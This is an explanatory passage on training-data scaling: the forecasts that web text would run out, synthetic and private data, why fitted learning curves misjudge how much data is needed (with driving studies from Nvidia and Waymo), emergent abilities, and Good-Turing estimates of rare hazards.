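Training on the same text four times is worth about as much as training once on 3.7 times as much different text, so almost nothing is lost by repeating it. Sixteen passes are worth about 10.6 times the original text, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.4 times.

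In this formula, extra passes eventually become useless but never do harm, whereas in practice they can. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) describes a model trained on 2 million tokens of artificial text for about 65 passes. Its loss on new text from the same source fell to a minimum and then rose by 2.0 to 5.4 nats on average, as the model memorised its examples. With 140 million tokens, so that little of the text repeated, the same model's loss rose by at most 0.004 nats after its minimum. Two million tokens is a tiny training set, so the experiment doesn't establish how many passes would harm a large model.

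To date the exhaustion of the stock, the group again combined past growth with expected compute. With 20 tokens per parameter, the formula C = 6 × N × D for training compute becomes

D = √(20 × C / 6)

If C is 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, D is about 400 trillion tokens, roughly the whole stock. The paper forecast a training run of that size in 2028, with an 80 percent interval of 2026 to 2032. Many developers use more tokens per parameter than this calculation assumes, which would bring the date forward. At five times the assumed ratio, the stock would run out in 2027, and at a hundred times, in 2025.

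### The forecast and the headlines

According to Epoch's summary of the revision, developers could keep improving models after the text ran out by making them larger and training them on the same text. By Hoffmann's formula, this would be equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in compute before the gains levelled off. Progress beyond 2030 would need something new, such as synthetic data, learning from images and video, or methods that need less data, and the group expected developers to succeed.

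Journalists mostly reported the predicted shortage but left out that expectation. Palazzolo, in *Are We Running Out of Training Data?*, came across the earlier forecast in a Stanford report and wrote that language models "may soon hit a quality wall". Fortune (2024) began its article on the revision with a warning that AI systems could soon run out of "what keeps making them smarter". The researchers had encouraged some of this. One of them, Tamay Besiroglu, compared the use of text to a gold rush and said that the field might have trouble keeping up its pace once the text was used up. Still, Besiroglu was describing a possible slowdown under stated conditions, which is a much weaker claim than a "quality wall".

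### How much text developers use

The 2022 forecast of demand was very accurate. By spring 2024, the software company Databricks had reportedly trained DBRX on 12 trillion tokens, and Llama 3 followed in April with 15 trillion. At Epoch's rule of thumb of 0.8 words per token, those are 9.6 and 12 trillion words. Training sets passed the estimated 9 trillion words of high-quality text within months of the forecast's median dates.

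Developers didn't run out of text, because the estimate of the supply was too low. Z.ai, a Chinese company, trained GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion tokens, up from 23 trillion for GLM-4.5, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*. DeepSeek trained the largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 33 trillion tokens, or about 26 trillion words, almost three times the old estimate of all the good text in the world.

It is too early to judge the 2024 forecast, whose median date is still two years away. DeepSeek trained on 33 trillion tokens, about 11 percent of the estimated stock. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, language training sets had grown 2.7-fold a year. If that growth had continued from Llama 3, the largest sets would now have about 200 trillion tokens, six times as many as DeepSeek's.

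A closed laboratory might have reached that amount without outsiders knowing. OpenAI and Google did not publish the sizes of the training sets for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, so Villalobos and colleagues used the training compute to estimate that each contained about 13 trillion tokens. The same method gives a rough figure for xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If all of that compute had gone into pretraining at 20 tokens per parameter, Grok 4 would have used about 41 trillion tokens. At 200 tokens per parameter, about the ratio for the larger Llama 3 model, the figure would be 130 trillion, and at 2,000 it would be 410 trillion. These estimates range from about a seventh of the stock to more than all of it, and xAI would have to disclose the ratio to narrow them down.

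Developers of open models usually publish the total amount of training data. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documents for 41 releases from 17 families of such models. They found that 37 releases met their standard for reporting the size of the training data, but only three met it for the mix of subjects and two for the mix of languages. In 11 of 24 comparisons between successive models, the later model had a lower overall score for openness.

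Even a published total is hard to compare with the stock. Developers divide text into tokens differently, so the 12.5 trillion tokens in *Motif 3* (2026) would be more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenisers its developers tested. Some totals also count repeated text. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists each source's size before and after repetition. Totals also include a growing share of text that people didn't write.

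### Synthetic and private text

Arcee, an American company, trained its model Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens. According to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), a partner company generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for the project. About 6.5 trillion of them came from programs that rephrased web pages. Rephrasing gives a model the same facts in different words, so it is more like repeating text than finding new text, though the variety may make memorising less of a problem.

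The main risk is that models trained on the output of other models will produce text that is less like human writing. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments in which several rounds of such training made the output increasingly uniform and unrealistic. Developers reduce the problem by mixing in human text. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) notes that with current methods, purely synthetic training data often does worse than a mixture that includes some human text.

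Synthetic data is most reliable where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, because developers can discard the mistakes. They can then generate a lot of data from a small amount of human material. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek's R1 model needed only tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems with checkable answers, from which it produced trillions of tokens of attempts. Developers now compete for this kind of material. In an Epoch newsletter, Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on environments, which are sets of tasks that a model practises on and a program scores.

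Private text is plentiful but hard to use. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social media platforms together hold about a quadrillion tokens, and that messaging apps hold about as many. Adding both to web text would postpone exhaustion by only about a year and a half, because demand grows so fast. Training on people's messages would be a serious breach of privacy, and competing companies own the data. Fortune reported in 2024 that OpenAI and Google were already paying for some high-quality sources. Paying people to write new text in bulk makes less sense. The group calculated that 10 million people typing all day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

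### Languages and fields with little text

A worldwide total hides shortages of particular kinds of text. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company Upstage, describes the scarcity of good Korean text as a fundamental challenge. Upstage prepared 19.7 trillion tokens for its model, including 4.5 trillion that other models had generated, and in the later phases of training up to 64 percent of the text was synthetic. Another Korean model, described in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), was trained on 8.2 trillion tokens that also included synthetic text. These developers faced the shortage well before 2028 and responded by generating text.

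Specialised skills have the same problem. Forethought, a research group, distinguishes a shortage of quantity from a shortage of coverage, where the data contain no examples of a skill. The web has plenty of finished spreadsheets but few records of how an expert built one step by step, so more web pages would not help much. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. In science, Epoch expects specialist data to remain essential where it has no substitute and collecting it takes special equipment. One example is the measured protein structures that researchers used to train AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes.

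### Whether progress slowed

Two years after the median forecast date for high-quality text to run out, overall AI progress shows no sign of the slowdown that headlines predicted. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on an index that combines many benchmarks, above the level projected from an earlier trend.

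Other sources are more pessimistic. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, describes a Stanford study which concludes that scaling is hitting limits, though such limits can come from chips, power or money as well as from text. Forethought claims more specifically that a lack of good web text slowed progress in 2025, compared with what more of it would have allowed, and that new techniques such as reinforcement learning made up the difference. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, likewise attribute major recent gains to more computing for reinforcement learning.

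If Forethought is right, text did become a constraint, as the forecasters said it would, but developers found a way around it, as their critics expected. Epoch's view is now close to this. In *AI in 2030*, it expects the usual sources of text to run out soon, possibly before 2030, but thinks there will be enough data to keep scaling until 2030 if either synthetic data or images and video prove useful enough. The claim about 2025 is difficult to test because it depends on how fast models would have improved if there had been more text.

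## Why a learning curve gives poor estimates of the data needed

Many of the forecasts about speech, Go and language were wrong because somebody found a better method or because nobody had defined the milestone. But even with the same model, kind of data and test, a developer can fit a learning curve that predicts the system's error quite well and still misjudge the amount of data needed by a factor of two, five or more.

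### Small errors in performance, large errors in data

The cause lies in the formula that turns a curve into a data threshold, n = (a / (E − c))^(1/b), where E is the target error, b the exponent and c the error floor. Suppose the curve is slightly too optimistic, so that the system's real error is always higher than predicted by an amount d. To reach the target, the developer has to collect data until the curve predicts an error of E − d. That multiplies the requirement by

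((E − c) / (E − c − d))^(1/b)

The error in the data estimate depends on the size of d relative to the distance between the target and the floor, and a small exponent magnifies the error. The table shows the multiplier when the curve is half a percentage point too optimistic.

| Distance from the estimated floor to the target | b = 0.5 | b = 0.25 | b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 percentage points | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2.4 times |
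| 2 points | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 18 times |
| 1 point | 4 times | 16 times | 1,024 times |
| 0.5 points | never | never | never |

Most researchers would be pleased to predict a system's error to within half a percentage point, but a miss of that size can still make the estimate of the data needed very wrong. Near the floor, the learning curve is so flat that very different amounts of data give almost the same error. The same miss does little harm far above the floor when the exponent is large.

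The same flatness makes the error easy to predict from the amount of data, because getting the amount wrong by a factor of two changes the predicted error only slightly. A curve can therefore predict performance accurately and still give useless estimates of the data needed to reach a given level of performance.

### Four curves through the same results

Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, measured how much this matters in practice. They used seven combinations of task and data. Three involved classifying photographs, and the others involved finding objects in photographs, locating objects around a car in three dimensions, or labelling the parts of a street scene. For most of these, they pretended to have only a tenth of the data. They trained the model on growing subsets of that tenth, fitted a curve to the results and used it to estimate how much data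 the model would need to reach a given score. They then checked the estimate against results from larger parts of each dataset.

They compared four shapes of curve that rise quickly and then flatten: a power law, a logarithm, an arctangent and what they call an algebraic root. The logarithm is much like the straight line that Moore had drawn for speech. The arctangent and the algebraic root bend towards a ceiling in different ways.

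All four curves, fitted to 600,000 ImageNet photographs, predicted the accuracy at 900,000 to within 1 to 6 percent. But when used to estimate how many images were needed for 67 percent accuracy, they missed the true figure of 900,000 by 120,000 to 310,000. The worst underestimate was 34 percent, which put the requirement at about 590,000 images, roughly the number the researchers had started with. A developer who trusted that curve would have concluded that no more images were needed.

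With only 125,000 images to fit, the arctangent predicted accuracy best, with a typical error of 3 percentage points, compared with 17 for the logarithm, 24 for the power law and 60 for the algebraic root. Yet its estimate of the data needed to reach the 67 percent target was about 4.5 million images, five times too many and more than three times the whole ImageNet collection. An arctangent flattens towards a ceiling, so if the target lies just below that ceiling, a small error in predicted accuracy produces a large error in the estimate of the data needed.

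The other three curves usually erred in the opposite direction. If a developer had collected data only once, on the strength of a single forecast, they would have supplied as little as 33 to 47 percent of the images needed for some ImageNet targets. (The group got closer by collecting data in several rounds and refitting the curve each time.)

A forecaster can also fit several curves and report the lowest and highest estimates as a range. Mahmood and colleagues did this with eight curves. When they started from a tenth of the data for locating objects in three dimensions, the range contained the true requirement 88 percent of the time. But on average it ran from about half to 31 times the true requirement, which is too wide for setting a budget.

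### Forecasting hours of driving at Nvidia

Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tried to forecast how much data a self-driving model at Nvidia would need. The model receives a camera image, the car's current motion and an instruction such as "turn", and predicts the car's path over the next three seconds. The group trained it on ten data sets of human driving, each twice the size of the one before, from 16 hours to 8,192. The recordings came from more than ten countries, and the test drives came from different places than the training drives. The main error measure was the distance between the predicted position after three seconds and where the human driver actually was.

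They fitted curves to the results up to 2,048 hours, then used the curves to estimate how much data the model would need to match the errors they had measured with 4,096 and 8,192 hours.

| Type of driving | Hours forecast | Hours actually needed |
|---|---|---|
| All driving | 2,593 | 4,096 |
| All driving | 4,793 | 8,192 |
| Keeping in lane | 4,931 | 8,192 |
| Changing lanes | 10,000 | 8,192 |
| Turning | 2,789 | 8,192 |

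The forecast was too low by a factor of 1.7 for all driving and by a factor of almost three for turning. That is fairly accurate compared with most data thresholds, but these forecasts extended to only four times the amount of data used to fit them. Doubling the data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours had reduced the error only from 93.6 to 91.2 centimetres, so misjudging the error by a centimetre or two was enough to shift the forecast by thousands of hours.

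Naumann and colleagues then used all ten results to estimate how much more data they would need to reduce the error further. A 1 percent reduction would take about 4,000 more hours, a 3 percent reduction about 29,000, and a 5 percent reduction about 273,000, or 33 times the amount they had.

Their fitted curve also implies a limit. They rescaled the error so that its highest value was 1, and on that scale the curve is

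error = 1.358 × hours^(−0.396) + 0.543

At 8,192 hours the part that data can still remove is

1.358 × 8,192^(−0.396) ≈ 0.0383

out of a total error of 0.5813. Unlimited data could therefore reduce the error by at most

0.0383 / 0.5813 ≈ 6.6 percent

On this curve, improving the Nvidia model by 6 percent would take more than 3 million hours of driving. The ten billion miles that Musk called necessary would be about 330 million hours at the average speed in these recordings, about 30 miles per hour. That much data would improve the model by about 6.5 percent. Tesla uses different models and selects its data, so this calculation doesn't predict Tesla's results, but it shows that a model close to its error floor improves little even with enormous mileage.

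However, the floor applied only to that model. When the group used an image-processing network about twice as large, the new model needed only about 3,000 hours of data to match what the old one had achieved with 8,192, and about 1,800 to match it on lane changes. A planner who assumed the first curve held for any driving model would have planned to collect hundreds of thousands of hours of data to get an improvement that a larger network could provide.

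### The floor is the hardest number to estimate

Far beyond the data, a fitted curve's predictions depend mostly on its estimated floor, the level at which it flattens out. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tested how stable that estimate is for language models by repeatedly fitting scaling laws to separate samples of 128 training runs at each of four small model sizes. The curves agreed well near the measurements, but their estimated floors varied greatly, and so did their predictions for much larger models. They concluded that nobody can estimate the floor reliably until the curve has visibly begun to flatten.

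The assumption made about the floor can reverse a practical decision. The group compared two designs that differ in where the network rescales its internal numbers. When they fitted a separate floor for each design, the one that had done worse in every test was predicted to overtake the other at sizes nobody had trained. When they assumed a common floor, it never caught up. The group could not tell from the measurements which assumption was right.

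Before training a model, developers choose settings such as how strongly each example adjusts its parameters, and small models are very sensitive to these choices. If a forecaster chooses these settings badly, the learning curve partly reflects those choices, which adds further noise. Lourie and colleagues found no recognisable law when they tried only four combinations of settings at each model size. They could see one with 64 combinations and fit it accurately with 256.

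### Steady gains at Waymo

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a study from Waymo, at first seems to contradict Nvidia's. Its dataset was 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human drivers, about 55 times as much as the Nvidia group had. Instead of camera images, its models received the positions and movements of nearby road users, the shape of the road and the state of the traffic lights over the past five seconds. They then predicted how up to eight road users would move over the next eleven seconds.

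The group trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters. As training compute grew more than a hundredfold, the loss fell steadily along a power law.

The main difference is that Naumann and colleagues mostly kept the model fixed and added data, while Waymo increased both together. The fixed model's limits showed up as a floor in the first case. At Waymo, the best model size grew about 1.5 times as fast as the best amount of data. Nvidia's result with the larger network is consistent with this. But Waymo's curve is plotted against compute, so it doesn't show how many hours of driving a given improvement would take.

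Waymo's results also bend slightly, and a curve with a floor fits them significantly better than one without. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that the floor comes mainly from limited data, overlapping examples and simplified scene descriptions, but they can't rule out that traffic itself is partly unpredictable. They also warn that they tested too narrow a range of compute to establish a scaling law for measures of driving quality.

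In a smaller experiment, researchers trained models only on the movements of other road users, leaving out Waymo's own car. Ten miles of this data helped the models as much as two to three miles of demonstrations by Waymo's drivers. Anyone setting a threshold in miles therefore also needs to specify whose driving the miles record.

### Predicting a path and driving a car

A learning curve can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. The driving results so far come from *open-loop* tests, in which a model predicts a path from a recorded scene and researchers compare it with the path the driver took. The prediction doesn't affect the rest of the scene. In a *closed-loop* test, the model steers a simulated car, so each mistake changes the situation it has to handle next.

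Naumann and colleagues tested their models in Nvidia's simulator, on two stretches of motorway with little traffic, and measured how far the car went before it left the road. The distance increased with training data up to 256 hours and then stayed at about one kilometre, while the open-loop error kept falling from 256 hours to 8,192. Someone relying only on the open-loop curve would have collected 32 times as much data for no improvement in the simulated driving. Making the training images look more like the simulator didn't help, and neither did enlarging the part of the model that plans the path.

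They attribute part of the gap to how the model learns. It imitates people who drive well, so most of its examples begin with the car in the middle of its lane. A small error moves the simulated car slightly to one side, where the model has seen few examples, so the next error is likely to be larger. More hours of good driving add few recordings of recoveries from such errors. They suggest training on recoveries, or letting the model learn while it drives in simulation.

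At Waymo, closed-loop failures did fall steadily as compute increased. The researchers ran 30-second simulations and counted a failure if the car collided or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Baniodeh and colleagues attribute the agreement between the two kinds of test to changing only the scale of one simple design, whereas many earlier studies had compared different designs. But Nvidia's group also kept its design largely fixed. The simulations also differed, in that Nvidia's model had to interpret artificial images and keep driving until it failed, while Waymo's received a ready-made description of the scene and had to drive for half a minute.

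*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports another plateau, in a model that learned to drive by imitation. The model improved in simulation until it had learned from about 20,000 nine-second scenes (some 50 hours), and then gained little. A model that learned by trial and error in the simulator had far fewer collisions with at most 10,000 scenes, so the imitation method, rather than the data, caused the plateau.

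They also examined what the models had learned by training simple classifiers to read the expected positions of other vehicles from the network's internal numbers. Models with more data were better at ignoring distant cars. In near-collisions, however, they often registered the dangerous vehicle too late, even when their overall scores were good. Near-collisions are rare, so doing badly in them can have little effect on a model's average score.

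Results at a small scale can also favour the wrong method. *DriveVLA-W0* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of turning a driving model's internal state into steering. The more complex methods often performed better on small public data sets, but a simpler one performed best after training on 70 million video frames. Curves fitted to the small data sets would not have predicted this reversal.

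### Abilities that appear suddenly

Extrapolating from smaller language models can fail because their results show no trend to extend. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not have been predicted from the smaller models' results. Google Research's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* gives the example of adding multi-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3 with between 100 million and 13 billion parameters did little better than chance, but the version with 175 billion did far better. A forecaster who extended the flat trend from the smaller models would have wrongly concluded that no amount of training was enough.

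*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that sudden jumps in ability come from how researchers score answers. A sum usually counts as correct only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets a five-digit answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of correct answers goes from 3 to 17 to 59 percent. When the three researchers gave partial credit on addition problems instead, they found gradual, predictable improvement, according to Quanta Magazine.

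If a model's accuracy on each digit of an addition answer improves predictably, a forecaster can extrapolate it and calculate when whole answers will be good enough. This works for addition because everyone agrees on what a partly correct answer is. The method is much harder to apply to a task such as finding the flaw in an argument.

Other researchers found jumps that a smoother score did not remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured how much probability models gave to the right answer on two sets of multiple-choice exams. That probability can rise by any small amount, but it still stayed flat until the model's loss had fallen below a certain level.

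Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that fits both sides' evidence. They trained models of the same size many times from different random starting parameters. On some tasks the models fell into two groups, those that had learned the skill and those that had failed, with few in between. The chance of success rose gradually with model size. A researcher who trains only one model of each size therefore sees a sudden jump at whichever size happens to succeed first.

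*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes the same randomness within single training runs. It tested ten versions of each of five small language models. A skill appeared abruptly when the model learned which earlier words to draw on for the task, and that happened at a different point in each run. For skills like these, a forecast should give the probability that a model has learned the skill after a certain amount of training, rather than a fixed threshold.

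An average score can also hide progress. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), scores on easy and hard questions can move in opposite directions as models grow, so the average looks flat.

### How often test scores follow a clean curve

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) checked how common such irregularities are by plotting scores on 46 language tasks from an earlier study against the models' loss. Only 18 tasks, or 39 percent, showed smooth improvement that a forecaster could extrapolate. On the other 28, scores fell as the models' loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to fit a curve, or showed no trend.

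Details of the experiment changed the result. Ten of the tasks also appeared in another study, and the trends looked clearly different on three of them. On a test of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, which used more answer choices. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend because its models were too similar in loss. Measuring the loss on different text could even reverse which training data seemed better. The three researchers relied on two existing sets of experiments, and they acknowledge that better techniques may make scores more predictable.

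Researchers at Apple soon gave a more optimistic answer. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 popular benchmarks. Earlier forecasters had often predicted the loss from compute and then the score from the loss, which adds the errors of both steps. The Apple group predicted the score directly, with the formula

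−ln(Q) = A / C^α

where Q is the share of correct answers, adjusted for guessing, C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted for each benchmark. They fitted it to smaller models and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions missed by 2 percentage points on average, and by 5.6 on a set of school mathematics problems.

These are good predictions of scores, but a small error in a predicted score can still mean a large error in the compute needed to reach it. If α were 0.2 and a model expected to score 90 percent scored 88, reaching 90 would take 2.6 times the planned compute. The formula also lets scores approach 100 percent, although mistakes in some benchmarks' answer keys keep even a perfect model below that. The group offers another version with a ceiling. The curves were fitted only to models that scored at least 5 points above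 chance, so the method can't forecast a skill that hasn't begun to appear.

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on the histories of 144 training runs to predict the rest of a new run from its first fifth, instead of looking for one formula for every task. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped curve, even though the curve was given the model's future loss. The S-shaped curve's errors were about four times as large on unfamiliar families of models as on familiar ones.

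The network also gave ranges meant to contain 80 percent of the results, and they contained 77.6 percent. But it forecast only five times ahead, within a run that had already started. Someone deciding whether to collect a hundred times more data needs to forecast much further ahead.

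## Why the same data buys different amounts of capability

Even a perfectly fitted learning curve describes only one mixture of data and one way of training. Another developer with the same number of miles, words or pictures can end up with a much better or worse system. The result depends on how many rare situations the task includes, what the data contain and how efficient the training methods are.

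### Two places with equally frequent hazards

Imagine two places to drive. The first has ten types of hazard, and a car meets each type once in 10 million miles. The second has 100,000 types, and a car meets each type once in 100 billion miles. In both places, a car meets some hazard about once every million miles:

10 / 10 million = 100,000 / 100 billion = 1 / 1 million

Suppose two places each produce about one driving hazard per million miles, but the first has 10 equally common types of hazard and the second has 100,000. A fleet that drives 100 million miles in either place records about 100 hazards. In the first place, it meets every type about ten times. In the second, it meets only about 100 types, leaving about 99,900 it has never met.

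Suppose that once a car encounters a type of hazard, the developers permanently fix how the fleet handles it. If T is the average distance between two hazards of the same type, the share of types the fleet has not encountered after n miles is e^(−n/T). The table shows the average distance the fleet then drives between hazards of types it has not encountered before.

| Miles driven so far | Ten common types | 100,000 rare types |
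|---|---|---|
| None | 1 million miles | 1 million miles |
| 100 million | 22 billion miles | 1.001 million miles |
| 10 billion | practically never | 1.1 million miles |
| 100 billion | practically never | 2.7 million miles |

The ten billion miles that Musk called necessary would be far more than enough in the first of the two places, but would remove less than a tenth of the surprises in the second.

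*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (Koopman, 2018) warns that if there are enough kinds of rare surprises, developers who only drive, wait for failures and fix them may never reach acceptable safety. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) considers a developer who has collected 100 million miles of road data. By the formula above, those data would be missing 37 percent of the event types that each occur, on average, once in 100 million miles. Together, the missing types could cause trouble much more often than once in 100 million miles.

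Koopman compares the problem to a lottery in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. A sample of a million tickets will probably contain no million-dollar prize, although those prizes matter most to the players. Hazards can also be new combinations of familiar things. A car at a fixed stop sign should stop and then go on when the way is clear, even if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole. But if a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign around.

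The example with two places exaggerates the difficulty by assuming that a car learns nothing about one type of hazard from another. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, using recordings from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. They removed two situations from the training data: steering around an obstacle on a highway and waiting to turn. As they added data on the other 21 types of situation, the model's errors in the two missing ones fell towards its errors in similar situations. It eventually handled highway obstacles better than some situations it had trained on.

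But learning from examples of a hazard can also fail. Koopman cites a March 2026 Wired report about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. Koopman thinks covering enough rare cases will take at least another decade, if developers can do it at all. Waymo's cars already have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so cars can have a good average safety record even if they still fail in rare cases. Koopman thinks today's driverless taxis depend on remote staff for the cases the software can't handle.

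### Estimating how much is still unseen

A developer can't count hazards that no car has met, but can estimate how often they will occur. McAllester and Schapire, in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, trace the method to Alan Turing's work on the German navy's Enigma codes. German operators picked three-letter sequences from a book, and some picked the same entries repeatedly. Turing wanted to know how likely the next sequence was to be one that had already appeared. I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing, published the analysis in 1953. The estimate is

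chance that the next event is of a new type ≈ (types seen exactly once) / (events seen)

The method works because an event whose type occurs only once in the record would have surprised someone who had seen all the other events. The share of such events therefore shows how often an event would have come as a surprise.

After 100 million miles, both fleets in the example have recorded about 100 hazards. The first fleet has almost certainly met every type of hazard more than once, so the estimate is close to zero. For the second fleet, the estimate is close to 100 percent because nearly all of the 100 types it has met have occurred only once. Because the mileage and the number of hazards are the same, only the repeats show that the first fleet is close to finished.

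McAllester and Schapire show that the estimate is off by at most 1/m on average, where m is the number of events. A single estimate can be further off. With 95 percent confidence, the true chance is no higher than the estimate plus

4.56 × √(4.09 / m)

This margin is 92 percentage points for 100 events, which makes the guarantee almost useless, and 9 points for 10,000 events. The margin is wide because the guarantee has to hold for any pattern of frequencies, and the estimate's error is usually smaller.

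The result also depends on how people sort events into types. If they describe each event in enough detail, every event is unique and the estimate is always 100 percent. The method counts a harmless surprise the same as a deadly one, and it assumes the world stays the same. In the mailing-list discussion with Strigini, Koopman noted that any change in a car's surroundings may invalidate earlier experience.

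*Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020) recommends a simpler measure, the rate at which surprises arise during testing. If they arise every hour, they will probably keep arising that often after release. Developers have to investigate near misses and odd but harmless behaviour, or the rate will look lower than it is. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends Turing's idea to situations that a system has encountered fewer than some minimum number of times, since one example may not be enough to learn from.

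### How rare events set the exponent

Hutter uses the same reasoning to explain the shape of learning curves. The learner in this model fails only on types it has never seen. If type i makes up a share pᵢ of the data, the expected error after n examples is

E = Σ pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^n

Each term is the chance that type i comes next times the chance that it has not appeared before. With a long tail of types, this error follows the same power law as in Novikov's model. After n examples, the learner has usually seen the types much more common than 1 in n, so most of the remaining error comes from types with a frequency of about 1 in n. A heavier tail has more of these types, which makes the exponent smaller.

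Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, apply the idea to skills. They assume that a network learns a skill, such as continuing a number sequence, after τ examples that use it. If the skill helps with a share p of the training examples, the network needs

n = τ / p

examples in total. This is a data threshold for one skill. It has no fixed value even in theory, because a developer can halve it by doubling the share of relevant examples.

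They tested the model on 500 artificial puzzles, some much more common in the data than others. Networks learned each puzzle rather suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average error fell smoothly as a power law. The evidence from real language models is weaker. They expected skill frequencies to fall with a slope of −1.08 on a logarithmic plot, based on how loss fell with model size. They then sorted 10,000 of a small language model's predictions into apparent skills and measured a slope of about −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

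That calculation left out the error floor, and *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) finds that including it changes the exponent by almost a factor of two. The expected slope would then be about −1.15, which fits the measurement equally well. Michaud and colleagues think their riskiest assumption is that everything a model learns comes in separate pieces. Most of the predictions they examined improved gradually over several model sizes.

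Another theory needs no list of skills. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* starts from the fact that distant words are only weakly related, so a model needs a lot of text to detect how they affect each other. More data let it use longer stretches of context. If the text needed to use n tokens of context grows as n^(2β), and the remaining avoidable loss falls as n^(−γ), the exponent for data is

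γ / (2β)

Both numbers can be measured from text, and the predicted exponent was consistent with the learning curves of trained models. In a different theoretical model, where data follow layers of grammar-like rules, the error falls along an S-shaped curve, so a task like that would have something close to a real data threshold. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) gives a formula for the amount of data at which the curve is steepest. That amount grows exponentially with the number of layers.

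Novikov warns that three mechanisms can produce learning curves of the same shape, so a power law isn't enough to identify which one is at work. In all of these theories, however, the exponent depends on the data, so an exponent measured on speech or text can't be used to predict the one for driving.

### Collecting the situations a system gets wrong

Zheng and colleagues measured the effect of changing the mixture of driving data while keeping the amount fixed. Their dataset had about four million short recordings of human driving, totaling about 30,000 hours and divided into 23 types of situation. In tests that compared the model's planned path with the driver's, the average error fell as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.188, so doubling the data cut the error by about 12 percent.

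They then kept the total at two million recordings and added more examples of two rare types on which the model did badly.

| Type of situation | Examples in the training data | Change in error |
|---|---|---|
| Lane changes involving a side road | 4,972, raised to 7,218 | 9.7 percent lower |
| Lane changes involving a side road | 4,972, raised to 21,836 | 32.9 percent lower |
| Moving from a side road to a main road | 643, raised to 1,485 | 16.9 percent lower |
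| Moving from a side road to a main road | 643, raised to 2,569 | 22.8 percent lower |

By the overall power law, cutting the error by 32.9 percent with randomly chosen data would take

(1 / 0.671)^(1/0.188) ≈ 8.3 times

as much data, or nearly 15 million more recordings. Choosing the right situations achieved it for this kind of lane change with about 17,000. The comparison is rough because the power law describes the average over all driving, and errors on one type may fall faster or slower. The added examples also took the place of others, and the group reported the effect only on the two types they had increased.

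In simulated driving, the scores for safety and comfort rose quickly at first, then more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 recordings. Zheng and colleagues suggest that further gains in safety may depend more on the mixture of data than on the amount. Their simulated situations differed somewhat from those in the other test, so the two sets of results aren't fully comparable.

Later studies also found that extra random data help least with difficult driving. The Nvidia group's 2025 forecast of the hours needed was furthest off for turning. In 2026, Jeon and colleagues found that when a model that imitates drivers was given more data, its internal predictions about nearby vehicles improved mainly for those going straight and much less for those turning or reversing. The model also drove worse when the researchers removed other vehicles from the scene, which should have made driving easier.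 It had apparently learned to rely on cars that were irrelevant to its path.

The amount of information a car collects per mile also depends on its sensors. Waymo (2026) argues from more than 200 million miles of driving that safe driverless service at scale needs lidar and radar as well as cameras. Lidar measures the shape of the surroundings with laser light, and radar can track moving objects through heavy rain or fog. Waymo's record is evidence that this combination works, but it doesn't show how well a car could drive with cameras alone.

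### Throwing examples away

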